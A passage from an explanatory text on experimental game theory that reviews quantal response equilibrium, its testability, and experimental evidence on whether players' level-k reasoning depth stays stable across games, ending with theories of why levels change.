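| B, then A | 22 | 0 |
| B in both | 21 | 43 |

If tastes are lasting, nobody chooses B in the first game and A in the second, because anyone who likes A enough to choose it when its expected advantage is 0.03 also chooses it when the advantage is 0.29. So with lasting tastes, QRE explains differences between people, but it no longer explains why one person would choose differently when playing the same game again. A model with both lasting tastes and passing errors could produce any result between those in the two columns.

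It is also unclear what exactly carries over when tastes last. A taste for the top row would attach to a different action if the experimenter reordered the rows. Altruism would not depend on the order of the rows, but how much an altruist likes an action depends on what the opponent is likely to do, and a QRE shock does not. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) defends the simpler shock as an approximation that may be useful when the stated payoffs are close to the true ones.

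They also list three conditions that must hold for players with private shocks to be fully rational: the shocks are independent across players, each player knows only their own, and everyone knows the payoffs and the distribution of the shocks. Two people who played each other repeatedly would learn about each other's lasting tastes, and the equilibrium would no longer describe them. This interpretation therefore suits experiments in which opponents keep changing. Researchers can test for independence across players only if they analyse players separately, but in symmetric games they usually pool everyone's choices.

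### Why unrestricted shocks can fit any data

So far the shocks to different actions have been independent and followed the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if either assumption is dropped, QRE can match any choice frequencies in any finite game, provided that each action has a positive frequency. This holds even if every shock still averages zero.

Goeree and colleagues illustrate the trick with a single person who chooses between options worth 1 and 2. To make this person choose the worse option 90 per cent of the time, we can leave the better option without a shock and add a shock to the worse one. That shock is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Nine times out of ten, the worse option then seems to be worth 3, and the person chooses it.

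Shocks with identical distributions can do the same if they depend on each other. For example, suppose the better option's shock is drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, and the worse option's shock is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum is above 20. Both shocks are then uniformly distributed from 0 to 20, and subtracting 10 from each would make their means zero. The worse option's shock is larger by 2 with probability 0.9 and smaller by 18 with probability 0.1, as before.

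This extends to a game if the researcher sets the players' beliefs equal to the observed frequencies. These beliefs determine the expected payoff of every action, so each player faces an ordinary choice among options of known value, and the researcher can construct shocks that produce the observed frequencies. The beliefs are then correct because they match how people play. If there are three actions and the target is 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the first action gets a very large positive shock half the time and a very large negative one otherwise. Independently, the second gets a somewhat smaller positive shock 60 per cent of the time and a negative one otherwise. People choose the first action when its shock is positive, the second when only the first's is negative, and the third when both are negative, which gives the target frequencies.

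A good fit in a single game is therefore evidence for QRE only if the researcher restricted the shocks in advance, and more data on the same game does not remove this requirement.

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call this criticism irrelevant in practice, because nearly all applications assume independent and identically distributed shocks. That assumption restricts the predictions, and if all players also share a single λ, the predictions must lie on one or a few curves in the space of possible choice frequencies. Haile and colleagues accept this but question the assumption, because larger payoffs might come with larger shocks, and similar actions might have similar shocks. They add that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment, which partly loosens the restriction.

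### Regular QRE

The 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues, a response to an earlier draft of the proof, restricts the response rule directly. A regular QRE is a QRE whose response rule meets four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interiority | People choose every action with positive probability |
| Continuity | Choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs |
| Responsiveness | If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, people choose it more often |
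| Monotonicity | People choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff |

Logit meets all four conditions. So do many rules that no model with additive shocks can produce if the shocks keep the same distribution when payoffs change, such as the Luce ratio rule with positive payoffs. The conditions also imply that two actions with equal expected payoffs have equal probabilities. If one were more likely, a tiny increase in the other's payoff would have to make the other more likely, so the probabilities would jump.

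These conditions rule out a lot even though they don't specify a formula. Take a version of Matching Pennies in which the row player gets 9 for Up against Left, 1 for Down against Right and −1 otherwise, while the column player gets 1 for a mismatch and −1 for a match. Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Up has a higher expected payoff than Down if p is above 1/6, and Left has a higher expected payoff than Right if q is below 1/2. If q were below 1/2, Left would have the higher payoff, so p would be above 1/2. But then Up would have the higher payoff and q would be above 1/2, which is a contradiction. Apart from the boundary, the only combinations left have q above 1/2 and p between 1/6 and 1/2, which is one sixth of all possible combinations.

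In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the row player chooses Up with probability q = 1/2, whatever the prize for Up against Left. In any regular QRE, a higher prize leads the row player to choose Up more often. Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did this, and it is one of the better arguments for QRE. QRE restricts the exact frequencies less. If each player may have a separate λ, logit QRE can match any point in the region that regular QRE permits. For instance, q = 0.8 and p = 0.3 require a λ of 0.87 for the row player and 0.71 for the column player.

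Haile and colleagues recommend testing QRE by comparing games while holding the distribution of shocks fixed. In one of their tests, the researcher ranks a player's actions by how much each action's expected payoff rises from one game to the next. If QRE holds with the same shock distribution, the player should choose the top-ranked action at least as often in the second game as in the first, and the same should be true of the top two actions combined, the top three, and so on.

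*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) uses a related test on a series of matching pennies games. For two games, with choice probabilities P and P′ and expected payoffs π and π′, the condition is

Σ (P′(a) − P(a)) × (π′(a) − π(a)) ≥ 0.

QRE requires choices to shift, on balance, towards actions whose payoffs have risen. The test of this condition rejected QRE for the pooled data, but it did not reject noisy responses to payoffs for more than half of the individual subjects. We would expect this if people respond to payoffs with errors but do not all respond in the same way. We might also see it if the test had too little data on each person to detect a violation.

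### A game that regular QRE cannot fit

Goeree and García-Pola designed a symmetric game, g2, in which people overwhelmingly made a choice that regular QRE rules out. The table gives your payoffs.

| | Opponent chooses R | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| You choose B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| You choose Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

The three actions R, B and Y have probabilities r, b and y. Y's expected payoff exceeds R's by 20(b − r) + 30y, and it exceeds B's by 20(y − r).

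Suppose B is the most likely action. Then b is at least as large as r, so Y has a higher expected payoff than R. By monotonicity, people choose Y more often than R, so y is larger than r. But then Y also has a higher expected payoff than B, so people choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption that B is the most likely action.

B never pays less than R and usually pays more. In every regular QRE of this game, Y is the most common choice, followed by B and then R, so B's frequency must be below 50 per cent. In the experiment, people chose B 88 per cent of the time and R and Y 6 per cent each.

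Logit QRE fits these data best at λ = 0.033, which gives about 25 per cent R, 36 per cent B and 39 per cent Y. Its misfit was still 23 times the threshold for rejection at the 1 per cent level. That calculation treats all 240 choices as independent, although they came from only 16 people, but the conclusion holds even if each person counts only once. In that case, 88 per cent would be about 14 of the 16 people, and the chance of at least 14 would be under 0.3 per cent if the true frequency were below one half.

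Everyone choosing B is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium of g2, since no choice earns more than 100 against an opponent who chooses B. It is one of the Nash equilibria that QRE never approaches, however small the noise. Y earns as much as B against an opponent who chooses B and more against one who chooses Y, so players who correctly expect an occasional mistaken Y will drift towards Y.

Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the assumption of correct beliefs must be dropped. Incorrect beliefs can explain why B was the most common choice, but not why its lead was so large. When asked what they expected, participants answered on average 25 per cent R, 52 per cent B and 23 per cent Y. B is the best reply to that belief, but only slightly better than Y, with an expected payoff of 81.6 compared with 81.2 for Y and 68.9 for R. To choose B 15 times as often as Y for a gain of 0.4, a logit player would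 need a λ of almost 7, and would then practically never choose R. Individual beliefs don't explain the large lead either, since only 54 per cent of choices in g2 were best replies to the belief that the same person had stated.

### Identical actions

In another of their games, g7, the actions R and B are duplicates, so they have the same expected payoff whatever a player believes. Beliefs therefore can't explain why people would choose one more often than the other. Under regular QRE, people must choose R and B equally often, and in this game they must choose Y more often than either. People chose R 65 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent and Y 6 per cent. The best-fitting λ was zero, meaning that logit QRE fit the data no better than purely random play.

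How strongly this counts against QRE depends on what the shocks are. If every decision brings a new shock, each choice between R and B is like the toss of a fair coin, and about 78 Rs against 35 Bs would be extremely unlikely. But the 120 choices came from only eight people. If each had a lasting taste for one of the duplicates, the imbalance would depend on only eight fair tosses, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29 per cent of the time. The imbalance between R and B is therefore good evidence against common noise that changes with each decision, but poor evidence against lasting tastes. The shortage of Y is harder to explain by lasting tastes. If Y were the most common action, each person would have at least a one-third chance of preferring it, and the chance that none of the eight did would be at most 4 per cent.

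The assumption of independent shocks also has a weakness when one action duplicates another. Suppose people choose equally often between two actions with the same payoff, and the experimenter then adds a copy of the first. Logit now gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, so the probability of choosing the first action or its copy rises from one half to two thirds, although the copy offers nothing new. Someone who sees the copies as one action would still choose the other action half the time. That is sensible, but regular QRE excludes it because it requires actions with equal payoffs to have equal probabilities.

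## Experiments on whether a person's level carries over between games

In a QRE where all players share one λ and every decision brings a new shock, Ann's choice in one game doesn't help us predict her choice in the next. If people have fixed levels, however, knowing Ann's level should let us predict her choice in any game, apart from errors. Researchers have tested this by following the same people across games. Early results were encouraging, but later, stricter tests found that levels carry over at best between very similar games.

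### Early signs of stable levels

Stahl and Wilson included a small test of stability in their 1995 study. According to Georganas and colleagues, Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's type from nine matrix games, then used three more games to calculate the probability that the person still had that type. They classed a person as stable if this probability was at least 15 per cent, and 35 of 48 people met that threshold.

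This test is easy to pass. If five types are equally likely beforehand and a person's choices in the last three games fit every type equally well, each type ends up with a probability of 20 per cent, and the person passes. The test therefore identifies only people whose later choices clearly contradict their earlier type, yet 13 of the 48 still failed.

Chong and colleagues had people play 22 matrix games in a fixed order. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that a person's average level in the first half of these games explained 37 per cent of the variance in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. Georganas and colleagues also cite some evidence from different kinds of games. De Sousa, Hollard and Terracol found that people who played non-strategically in ten beauty contests were more likely to do so in the 11–20 game too.

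*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) provides the most detailed evidence for stable levels. Its 88 participants played 16 guessing games without feedback, each time trying to match a given multiple of their partner's guess. The multiples and permitted ranges varied between games, so each type of player should make a distinctive series of guesses. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses, so people would rarely match a prediction by chance.

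Nevertheless, 43 of the 88 people (48.9 per cent) exactly matched the predictions of one type in at least seven of the 16 games.

| Type | People | Share of their guesses that matched exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 20 | 68 |
| Level-2 | 12 | 72 |
| Level-3 | 3 | 48 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 54 |

Random errors around some other rule could hardly produce so many exact matches. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also trained a separate group to identify a particular type's guesses, and a large majority succeeded. The researchers concluded that the people who reasoned one or two steps did so because of their beliefs about others, not because they were confused about the game.

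The other 45 people are harder to classify. To check whether the list of types was missing a rule, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each participant's 16 guesses as a possible type. If another participant's guesses predict Ann's better than any theoretical type does, Ann may be using a rule that is not on the list. After making this check and accounting for which numbers people looked up before guessing, they could reliably classify 55 of the 88 participants.

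Even people with a clear type followed it more closely in some games than in others. Those who seemed to be level-2, level-3 or equilibrium players strayed from their type much more often when one player's multiple was below 1 and the other's was above 1. In the 72 decisions where equilibrium and level-3 reasoning gave different numbers, the eight equilibrium players missed the equilibrium number 44 times, always in the direction of the level-3 guess. Their behaviour thus looks like a mixture of the two rules, with the balance depending on the game.

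### Ten games from two families

Georganas and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether levels persist. They recruited 116 students at Ohio State University, who first took five short quizzes:

- ten IQ questions
- a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes
- a memory test with strings of digits
- the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick but wrong answer
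- a bidding problem in which every positive bid loses money on average.

The students then played four undercutting games and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, without feedback. In each game they made three choices: one against a random opponent, one against the participant with the highest total quiz score and one against the participant with the lowest. After the last game they could go back and revise their choices up to four times.

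In the undercutting game described in the section on level-k models, players choose a number from 1 to 7. Level-1 players choose 4, level-2 players 3 and level-3 players 2. Another version has numbers from 1 to 9, and 6 takes the place of 4 in the rules. Level-1 players should then choose 6, which is the best choice against random play because it wins against 7, 8 and 9 and loses only to 5. Level-2 players should therefore choose 5 and level-3 players 4. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose 1.

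The remaining two versions extend the range of numbers or raise one of the prizes, but each level's choice is the same as in the original game. Someone who is always level-1 should therefore choose 4 in three of the games and 6 in the other.

### How often people kept their level

Georganas and colleagues measured stability by the probability that a person has the same level in two different games. Like the repetition rates in the first section, this figure needs a baseline. If a share pₖ of the population is at level k, and people draw a new level at random for each game, the probability of drawing the same level twice is

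Σ pₖ².

In the undercutting games, the average shares were 6.7 per cent for level-0, 31.0 for level-1, 22.4 for level-2, 7.1 for level-3 and 32.8 for equilibrium players. The squares of these shares sum to 26.3 per cent.

| Comparison | Same level (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Between two undercutting games | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Between two guessing games | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| Between the two families | 27.3 | 29.4 |

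For the comparison between families, the researchers estimated one level from a person's four undercutting games and another from the six guessing games.

Levels persisted within the undercutting games. Georganas and colleagues report in their 2012 draft that 39 per cent of people had the same level in all four games and 63 per cent in at least three. Habit could explain part of this, since a person who likes the number 4 would count as level-1 in three of the games. But it can't explain all of it, because levels were clearly correlated between every pair of undercutting games, including the pairs in which a person at level 1, 2 or 3 has to change number to stay at that level.

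Within the guessing games, the gain over chance was statistically significant (p = 0.003) but too small to be very useful. Only 6 per cent of people had the same level in all six games. Of the 43 people who had the same level in at least four, 37 were level-1, which the usual error model tends to assign even when guesses are random.

People's levels showed no sign of persisting between the two families. The figures of 27.3 and 29.4 per cent are both based on an average of the two families' level distributions, although these differed considerably. Half the people were level-1 in the guessing games, compared with 28 per cent in the undercutting games. Counting people directly from the published table leads to the same conclusion. Of the 116 people, 29 (25.0 per cent) had the same level in both families, compared with about 32 (27.3 per cent) expected if the two levels were unrelated.

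A low rate of agreement can come from errors in measuring levels as well as from changes in them. Suppose everyone has a fixed level, but a single choice reveals it only with probability c and otherwise gives a random label, which is level k with probability pₖ. Two labels then agree with probability c² + (1 − c²)Σpₖ². The undercutting result fits this model if c is about 0.65, so levels could be constant and measured with a fair amount of error. For the guessing games, c would have to be only 0.23, so a guess would reveal little about a person's level.

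If measurement error were the main problem, using more games for each estimate should help. It did help with Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, as the 2012 draft shows, but not with the new guessing games. People may not have used level-k reasoning in the guessing games at all, so it is hard to say that they changed their depth of reasoning between the two families of games.

### Rankings, quizzes and stronger opponents

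Even if people's levels change from game to game, their order might not, so that Ann's level is always at least as high as Bob's. Georganas and colleagues counted how often this order reversed among pairs of people whose levels differed in both of the games being compared. If levels were random, it would reverse half the time.

In the undercutting games, about 23 per cent of these pairs switched order, far fewer than chance would produce. In the guessing games, 47 per cent did. Between the two families of games, 52 per cent switched, so the person with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games. Ranking people therefore predicted no better than the levels themselves.

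The researchers also tested whether some games are harder for everyone, which would make people's levels rise and fall together. They found some evidence of this in the undercutting games, but it came entirely from the version that starts at 6. In that version, 44 per cent of people were classified as equilibrium players, compared with 28 or 29 per cent in the others. Some of this difference may come from the method. A level-4 player should choose 3 in this version, but the researchers allowed only for levels 0 to 3 and the equilibrium type. When nothing else is known about the person, their formula assigns a choice of 3 to the equilibrium type by a small margin.

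The quizzes predicted a person's level poorly. In the undercutting games, people at levels 0 and 1 did worse at recognising emotions, as we might expect if they think less about other people's minds. In the guessing games, only the Cognitive Reflection Test was related to level, and level-2 players scored higher on it than level-3 and equilibrium players. Across five quizzes and two families of games, only two of the ten relationships were significant, and neither appeared in both families.

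Earnings help explain the result for the Cognitive Reflection Test. People with higher scores chose more profitable actions, and these were usually the level-2 actions because so many other people played like level-1. A good player may therefore be classified as level-2 without using level-k reasoning. For the same reason, a higher level does not necessarily mean greater skill.

In the undercutting games, people's levels were higher against the opponent with the best quiz score than against the one with the worst (p = 0.039), but in the guessing games the opponent had no significant effect. Neither the quizzes nor people's usual levels predicted who would raise their level. Equilibrium players were the least likely to change, even against the weakest opponent. Georganas and colleagues suggest that these people may play the equilibrium whoever their opponent is.

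### How much the instructions matter

Georganas and colleagues used the same guessing games as Costa-Gomes and Crawford, but their participants matched a type's prediction exactly in only 14.2 per cent of guesses, compared with the 0.7 per cent expected from random guessing. About half of the matches were level-1 guesses, and none were level-3. Most of the others were equilibrium guesses, mainly from one game in which the equilibrium number was also the lowest permitted one.

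Georganas and colleagues give the corresponding figure for the older experiment as 48.9 per cent of observations, but this is identical to the share of people, 43 of 88, who often matched one type. Their 2012 draft also gives 19.5 per cent of guesses, which seems too low. According to Costa-Gomes and Crawford's own counts, the 43 people with a clear type made 446 exact guesses, which is already 32 per cent of the 1,408 guesses made by all 88 participants. Exact matches were therefore at least twice as common in the older experiment.

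Georganas and colleagues think that the instructions caused this difference. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants read 19 screens of instructions and took a test. They had to work out, for example, which guess would earn them the most if their partner guessed 500, and what their partner's best reply would be to a guess of their own. Those who failed could not take part, and the rest played four practice rounds. The students at Ohio State read five printed pages that explained the payoffs with formulas, graphs and two worked examples, and did not have to calculate any best replies.

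On this view, people have several ways of approaching a new game, and training in best replies makes level-k reasoning more likely. A matrix might have a similar effect because it shows the opponent's payoffs next to the player's own. In another part of their experiment, Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Very few people chose it, and the pattern of guesses hardly changed, which suggests that many people were not looking for a best reply in these games.

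The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The two experiments took place at different universities, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford recruited students from quantitative courses. Their test trained participants, but about 20 per cent of those in the main version of the experiment failed it or withdrew, and those who remained might have matched level-k better even with shorter instructions. A proper test of the explanation would assign people at random to long or short instructions and keep everyone in the sample.

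Training did not make levels constant, either. When Georganas and colleagues estimated a separate level for each of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games, people had the same level in two games 41.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 32.3 per cent expected by chance. Among pairs of people whose levels differed from each other in both games, 36 per cent switched order. Both results lie between those for the new guessing games and those for the undercutting games. Levels were more stable when each estimate used several games. With two estimates per person, each based on eight games, rankings were at best about as stable as in the undercutting games.

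### A test that does not estimate levels

All these results depend on how researchers assign levels to people. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, found a way to detect changes of level directly from people's choices. An earlier working paper by Cooper and colleagues describes the experiment, in which 224 students at the University of Valencia each played 20 games of five kinds without feedback. In every game, two players each chose a multiple of ten from 110 to 200.

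| Game | A player's payoff |
|---|---|
| Price competition | The player with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns α per cent of it |
| Minimum effort | The lower of the two numbers, minus α per cent of the player's own number |
| Traveller's dilemma | The lower of the two numbers, plus α for the player who chose it and minus α for the other |
| 11–20 game | The player's own number, plus α if it is exactly 10 below the other's |
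| All-pay auction | 110 minus the player's own bid, plus α for the higher bidder |

Three of the games have special rules for ties. Each player has their own α, either 20 or 80, so each game has four versions. Changing the opponent's α affects the opponent's payoffs but not the player's own.

The minimum effort game shows how this reveals a person's level. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, whatever the opponent's α is, and so responds only to their own α. Raising one's number by 10 adds 10 to the payoff if the opponent's number is at least as high as the new one, and either way it costs 2 if one's own α is 20 or 8 if it is 80. Raising the number is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability that the opponent's number is high enough is above 20 or 80 per cent respectively. A level-1 player thus chooses 180 or 190 when their α is 20 and 120 or 130 when it is 80.

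A player who is certain of the opponent's number does best to choose the same number, whichever α applies. A level-2 player therefore copies the expected choice of a level-1 opponent, which depends only on the opponent's α. Level-3 players again respond only to their own α, and this alternation continues at higher levels. The same holds for price competition and the traveller's dilemma, so in these three games nobody with a fixed level above 0 should respond to both players' α.

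In each kind of game, a person faces two changes in their own α and two in the opponent's. Cooper and colleagues called a person weakly consistent with level-1 if both changes in their own α moved their choice in the predicted direction, and strongly consistent if they also did not react to the opponent's α as a level-2 player would. The definitions for level-2 mirror these. The method counts level-3 players as level-1, so a person who switches between these two levels still appears consistent.

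In each of the three games, a little over half of the people were weakly consistent with level-1, but only about a fifth were strongly consistent. Fewer than a fifth were even weakly consistent with level-2, and almost nobody was strongly consistent with it. Only one of the 224 people was strongly consistent with the same level in all three games. Allowing each person a different level in each kind of game did not raise this number.

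The last result gives no sign of a stable minority who always reason to the same depth. If a fifth of people pass in each game, and passing in one game is unrelated to passing in another, we should expect about two people to pass in all three, and one did.

A person who makes random mistakes could also fail this test. If a true level-1 player reacts correctly to each change with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting all four right is 66 per cent, and for all 12 changes in the three games it is 28 per cent. The test also assumes that a level-2 player expects everyone else to be level-1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, level-2 players expect to meet some level-0 players as well. With an average of 1.5 steps, they should make the following choices in the minimum effort game, taking the lower number where two are equally good:

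| Own α, opponent's α | Level-1 | Level-2 in level-k | Level-2 in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 80, 20 | 120 | 180 | 150 |
| 20, 80 | 180 | 120 | 150 |
| 80, 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The player in the last column has a fixed level but responds to both players' α, so the test would wrongly count them as inconsistent. Such players can't explain most of the failures, though, because they would be weakly consistent with level-2, and fewer than a fifth of the people were.

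### Other explanations for the changes

To allow for mistakes, Cooper and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with noisy best replies. In this model, an estimated 11 per cent of people keep one level throughout, 46 per cent draw a new level for each kind of game, and 43 per cent draw a new level for every game. The first two groups, together 57 per cent of people, keep the same level within one kind of game. This is far more than the direct test suggests, and it agrees better with the stability that Georganas and colleagues found in the undercutting games. Both experiments indicate that few people keep one level across different kinds of games.

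The result held in a wide variety of other models, which makes it less likely that one assumption produced it. Cooper and colleagues also cite Kline (2017), who analysed Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data with a different model and found that the most common type of person used more than one decision rule. The direct test needs few assumptions about level-0 players, who can favour some numbers over others as long as their choices don't depend on α. But if people imagine a level-0 player who is drawn to high payoffs, a change in α could change the choices they expect from that player, and even people with a fixed level might then respond to both players' α.

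Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, even though Cooper and colleagues always put the 11–20 games and the auctions last, when people were most likely to be tired. With a bonus of 20 in the 11–20 game, any number below 180 pays less than 200 does, whatever the opponent chooses. People avoided these numbers 92 per cent of the time. In the auctions with a prize of 20, they avoided bids above 130 98 per cent of the time. Someone choosing at random would have avoided such choices only 30 per cent of the time in either case. But people only had to understand their own payoffs to avoid them, so they could still have found it difficult to work out what an opponent would do.

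Cooper and colleagues' instructions included worked examples for each kind of game, and people had to show they could read a payoff table before taking part. This makes it less likely that they misunderstood the rules. The test did not require them to find best replies, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford's did, so the experiment does not show whether training people to do so would have made their levels more stable.

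People might also change their level because they change their minds about how deeply others think. This is a natural explanation when the games are of different kinds, but less so when they are four versions of one game that differ only in α. People received all four versions together on paper and could compare them before handing in their answers, so Cooper and colleagues see no obvious reason for beliefs about others' levels to vary much between versions. They inferred this from the design and did not ask people what they believed. Showing the versions side by side may also have drawn attention to changes in α that people would otherwise have ignored.

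People who switched between levels were more likely to use a deeper level when it would have earned more, but this incentive did not make them more consistent. The researchers also measured ability with 15 puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. People with higher scores used higher levels more often, but they did not stick to one level more than others did. If confusion had caused the switching, we would expect the best reasoners to switch least. Cooper and colleagues propose instead that people switch because they dislike relying on uncertain beliefs about their opponents, as discussed in the next section.

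### Stable rules that are not levels

A person whose level changes may still be following a stable rule. Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle asked people who had played guessing games to reproduce their own earlier guesses. Some succeeded even though their guesses fit no level-k type. Unless they remembered the numbers, they must have had a method they could reapply. For example, a person who always chose a number near the middle of their own range would be easy to predict, but a researcher who looked only for levels might classify them as level-1 in one game and level-3 in the next.

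A person's reasoning can also be steadier than their choices, as in the 2026 experiment with written messages described in the first section. Low agreement between a person's estimated levels in different games is therefore good evidence against using a fixed level to predict choices, but weaker evidence that people have no stable way of thinking about games.

### Predicting a population instead of a person

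One defence of level-k, which Cooper and colleagues make themselves, is that many applications need only the overall distribution of choices. If a quarter of people are level-2 in every game, it doesn't matter for these applications whether they are the same people each time. Cooper and colleagues tested this argument by fitting their model to four of the five kinds of games and using it to predict the fifth. The model predicted the overall pattern of choices well, even though 89 per cent of people switched between levels. Choices in the 11–20 game also resembled those in the experiment by Arad and Rubinstein that introduced the game.

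This supports level-k as a model of populations, but it depends on the games being similar. All five kinds of game used the same numbers from 110 to 200, and the same people played them. Cooper and colleagues attribute the success to this similarity. In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, the distribution of levels was stable across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. The estimated share of level-0 players was 1 per cent in one guessing game and 43 per cent in another, where many people chose numbers well above those the higher levels predict. Using the distribution from one of these two games to forecast choices in the other would have failed.

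Researchers who care only about populations also need to allow for people changing levels when they estimate the model. When Cooper and colleagues forced everyone to keep one level, the estimated levels rose a little, and the estimated noise rose considerably because changes of level then counted as mistakes. Someone who used these estimates in a new game could get the average choice roughly right but would predict too many costly errors.

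The overall distribution of levels is also not enough to forecast play in a new game when the players are a selected group, such as people who have played like level-2 before. Among people who were level-2 in one undercutting game, 57 per cent were level-2 again in another, compared with 22 per cent of all players, so a forecast based on the whole population would greatly underestimate level-2 play in this group. This selection would matter much less for the guessing games. Of the 31 people who were level-2 in the undercutting games as a whole, five were level-2 in the guessing games, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

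## Theories of why a person's level changes

As Georganas and colleagues point out, a level that changes from game to game helps us predict a person's choices only if we know in advance when it will rise or fall. Researchers have attributed changes in level to the effort of thinking, beliefs about opponents, dislike of uncertainty and the difficulty of the game. Some of these theories specify much more than others before anyone plays.

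### Limits and beliefs

Someone who takes the level-2 action may be unable to reason any further, or may be able to but expect the opponent to stop after one step. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, show that level-k models usually don't distinguish between these explanations. They describe a player with two numbers. The level k represents the player's belief that the opponent is at level k − 1, and n counts the steps of reasoning the player completes from that belief. They prove that a player is sure to take the level-k action only if n is at least k.

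In the Paris game from the first section, a level-3 column player believes that the row player is level-2 and will choose Middle, so their best reply is Right. If this column player completes only two steps, they can work out that the row player will best-reply to some belief, but not which one. That rules out Top, which isn't the best reply to any belief. Right is the best reply to Middle and Centre is the best reply to Bottom, so the column player might choose either Right or Centre.

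In Liu and Ziegler's model, players can reason without limit but behave like level-k players if they hold certain beliefs about their opponents. An estimated distribution of levels may therefore reflect those beliefs rather than limited reasoning ability.

Their framework also shows that a level means little by itself. If we assume only that people believe their opponents are at lower levels, and leave level-0 behaviour open, then a person at any level above 0 might take any action that is a best reply to some belief. In the Paris game, a row player at level 1, 3 or 10 could choose either Middle or Bottom. A "change of level" is therefore meaningful only once the researcher has specified level-0 behaviour and the beliefs at each level.

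Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, look for evidence of limits and beliefs in people's choices. In their introductory example, Ann and Bob play two games. Bob's payoffs are the same in both:

| | Ann chooses a | Ann chooses b | Ann chooses c | Ann chooses d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob chooses a | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Bob chooses b | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
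| Bob chooses c | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob chooses d | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Ann's payoffs are also the same, except that her actions have different labels. Her best action, whatever Bob does, is a in the first game and d in the second. If Bob is certain that Ann will choose her best action, he should choose b in the first game and a in the second. If he thinks that she ignores her payoffs, he has no reason to expect her to act differently in the second game, so he should choose the same action in both.

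Bob may also think that Ann has some method without being sure that it is sensible. Suppose he believes there is an 80 per cent chance that she chooses her best action and a 20 per cent chance that she chooses the row containing her lucky number, 6. That row is c in the first game and a in the second. Bob's best replies are then d and a. This pattern shows that he has thought about how Ann will respond to her payoffs. He is able to think about her reasoning, but departs from b and a because he doubts her rationality.

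In an experiment based on this idea, at least 60 per cent of people kept reasoning about others beyond the point where they were willing to assume that others were rational. They also earned more on average than the rest. The estimate assumes that every choice is a best reply to some belief, so someone who carelessly changed their action between games could appear to be reasoning about the opponent.

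### When another step is worth taking

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta 2014; published as an article in 2016) combines limits and beliefs in one theory. Each step of reasoning k has a cost c(k), which depends on the person and the kind of game, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs. A person keeps reasoning until the next step's cost exceeds its value, and the number of steps taken is that person's limit in the game. People look only one step ahead, so someone who finds the third step too hard never discovers that the fourth would have been easy.

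Ann's action also depends on her opponent, because she plays one level above the level she expects from them. She can't imagine reasoning that she hasn't done herself, so the highest level she can expect is one below her own limit.

Alaoui and Penta apply the theory to a modified 11–20 game. Each player chooses a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who chooses one less than the opponent gets a bonus of 20 or 80 tokens, and if both choose the same number, each gets a bonus of 10. If a level-0 player chooses 20, a level-1 player chooses 19, a level-2 player chooses 18, and so on down to 11.

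To see how higher stakes can raise Ann's level, suppose a further step is worth as much to a player as the bonus. Ann has the costs in the table below and beliefs about the costs of two possible opponents, Bob and Carol.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's cost | 5 | 12 | 18 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| Bob's cost | 10 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Carol's cost | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 50 | 70 |

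With a bonus of 20, Ann takes three steps, since the fourth would cost 35. She expects Bob to take one step, so she plays as level-2 and chooses 18. Carol would take four steps, but Ann stops at three, so she treats Carol as level-2 and chooses 17.

| | Both bonuses 20 | Only Ann's bonus 80 | Both bonuses 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's limit | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann's number against Bob | 18 | 18 | 16 |
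| Ann's number against Carol | 17 | 15 | 15 |

Raising only Ann's bonus does not change her choice against Bob, because her belief about him determines that choice. Against Carol, the limit of Ann's own reasoning determines her choice, so a larger bonus leads her to choose a lower number.

We can derive some predictions from the theory without knowing the costs. Raising both bonuses should never lead anyone to choose a higher number, and neither should facing an opponent who seems more sophisticated. How far the number falls depends on the costs, which we can only infer from choices. The predictions also apply only to games with the same actions and the same chain of best replies. Ann's costs may be quite different in an undercutting game and a guessing game, so the theory can't predict which game she should play at a higher level. Yet changes between these two families of games most need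 explaining, because levels did not carry over between them.

### Higher stakes and different opponents

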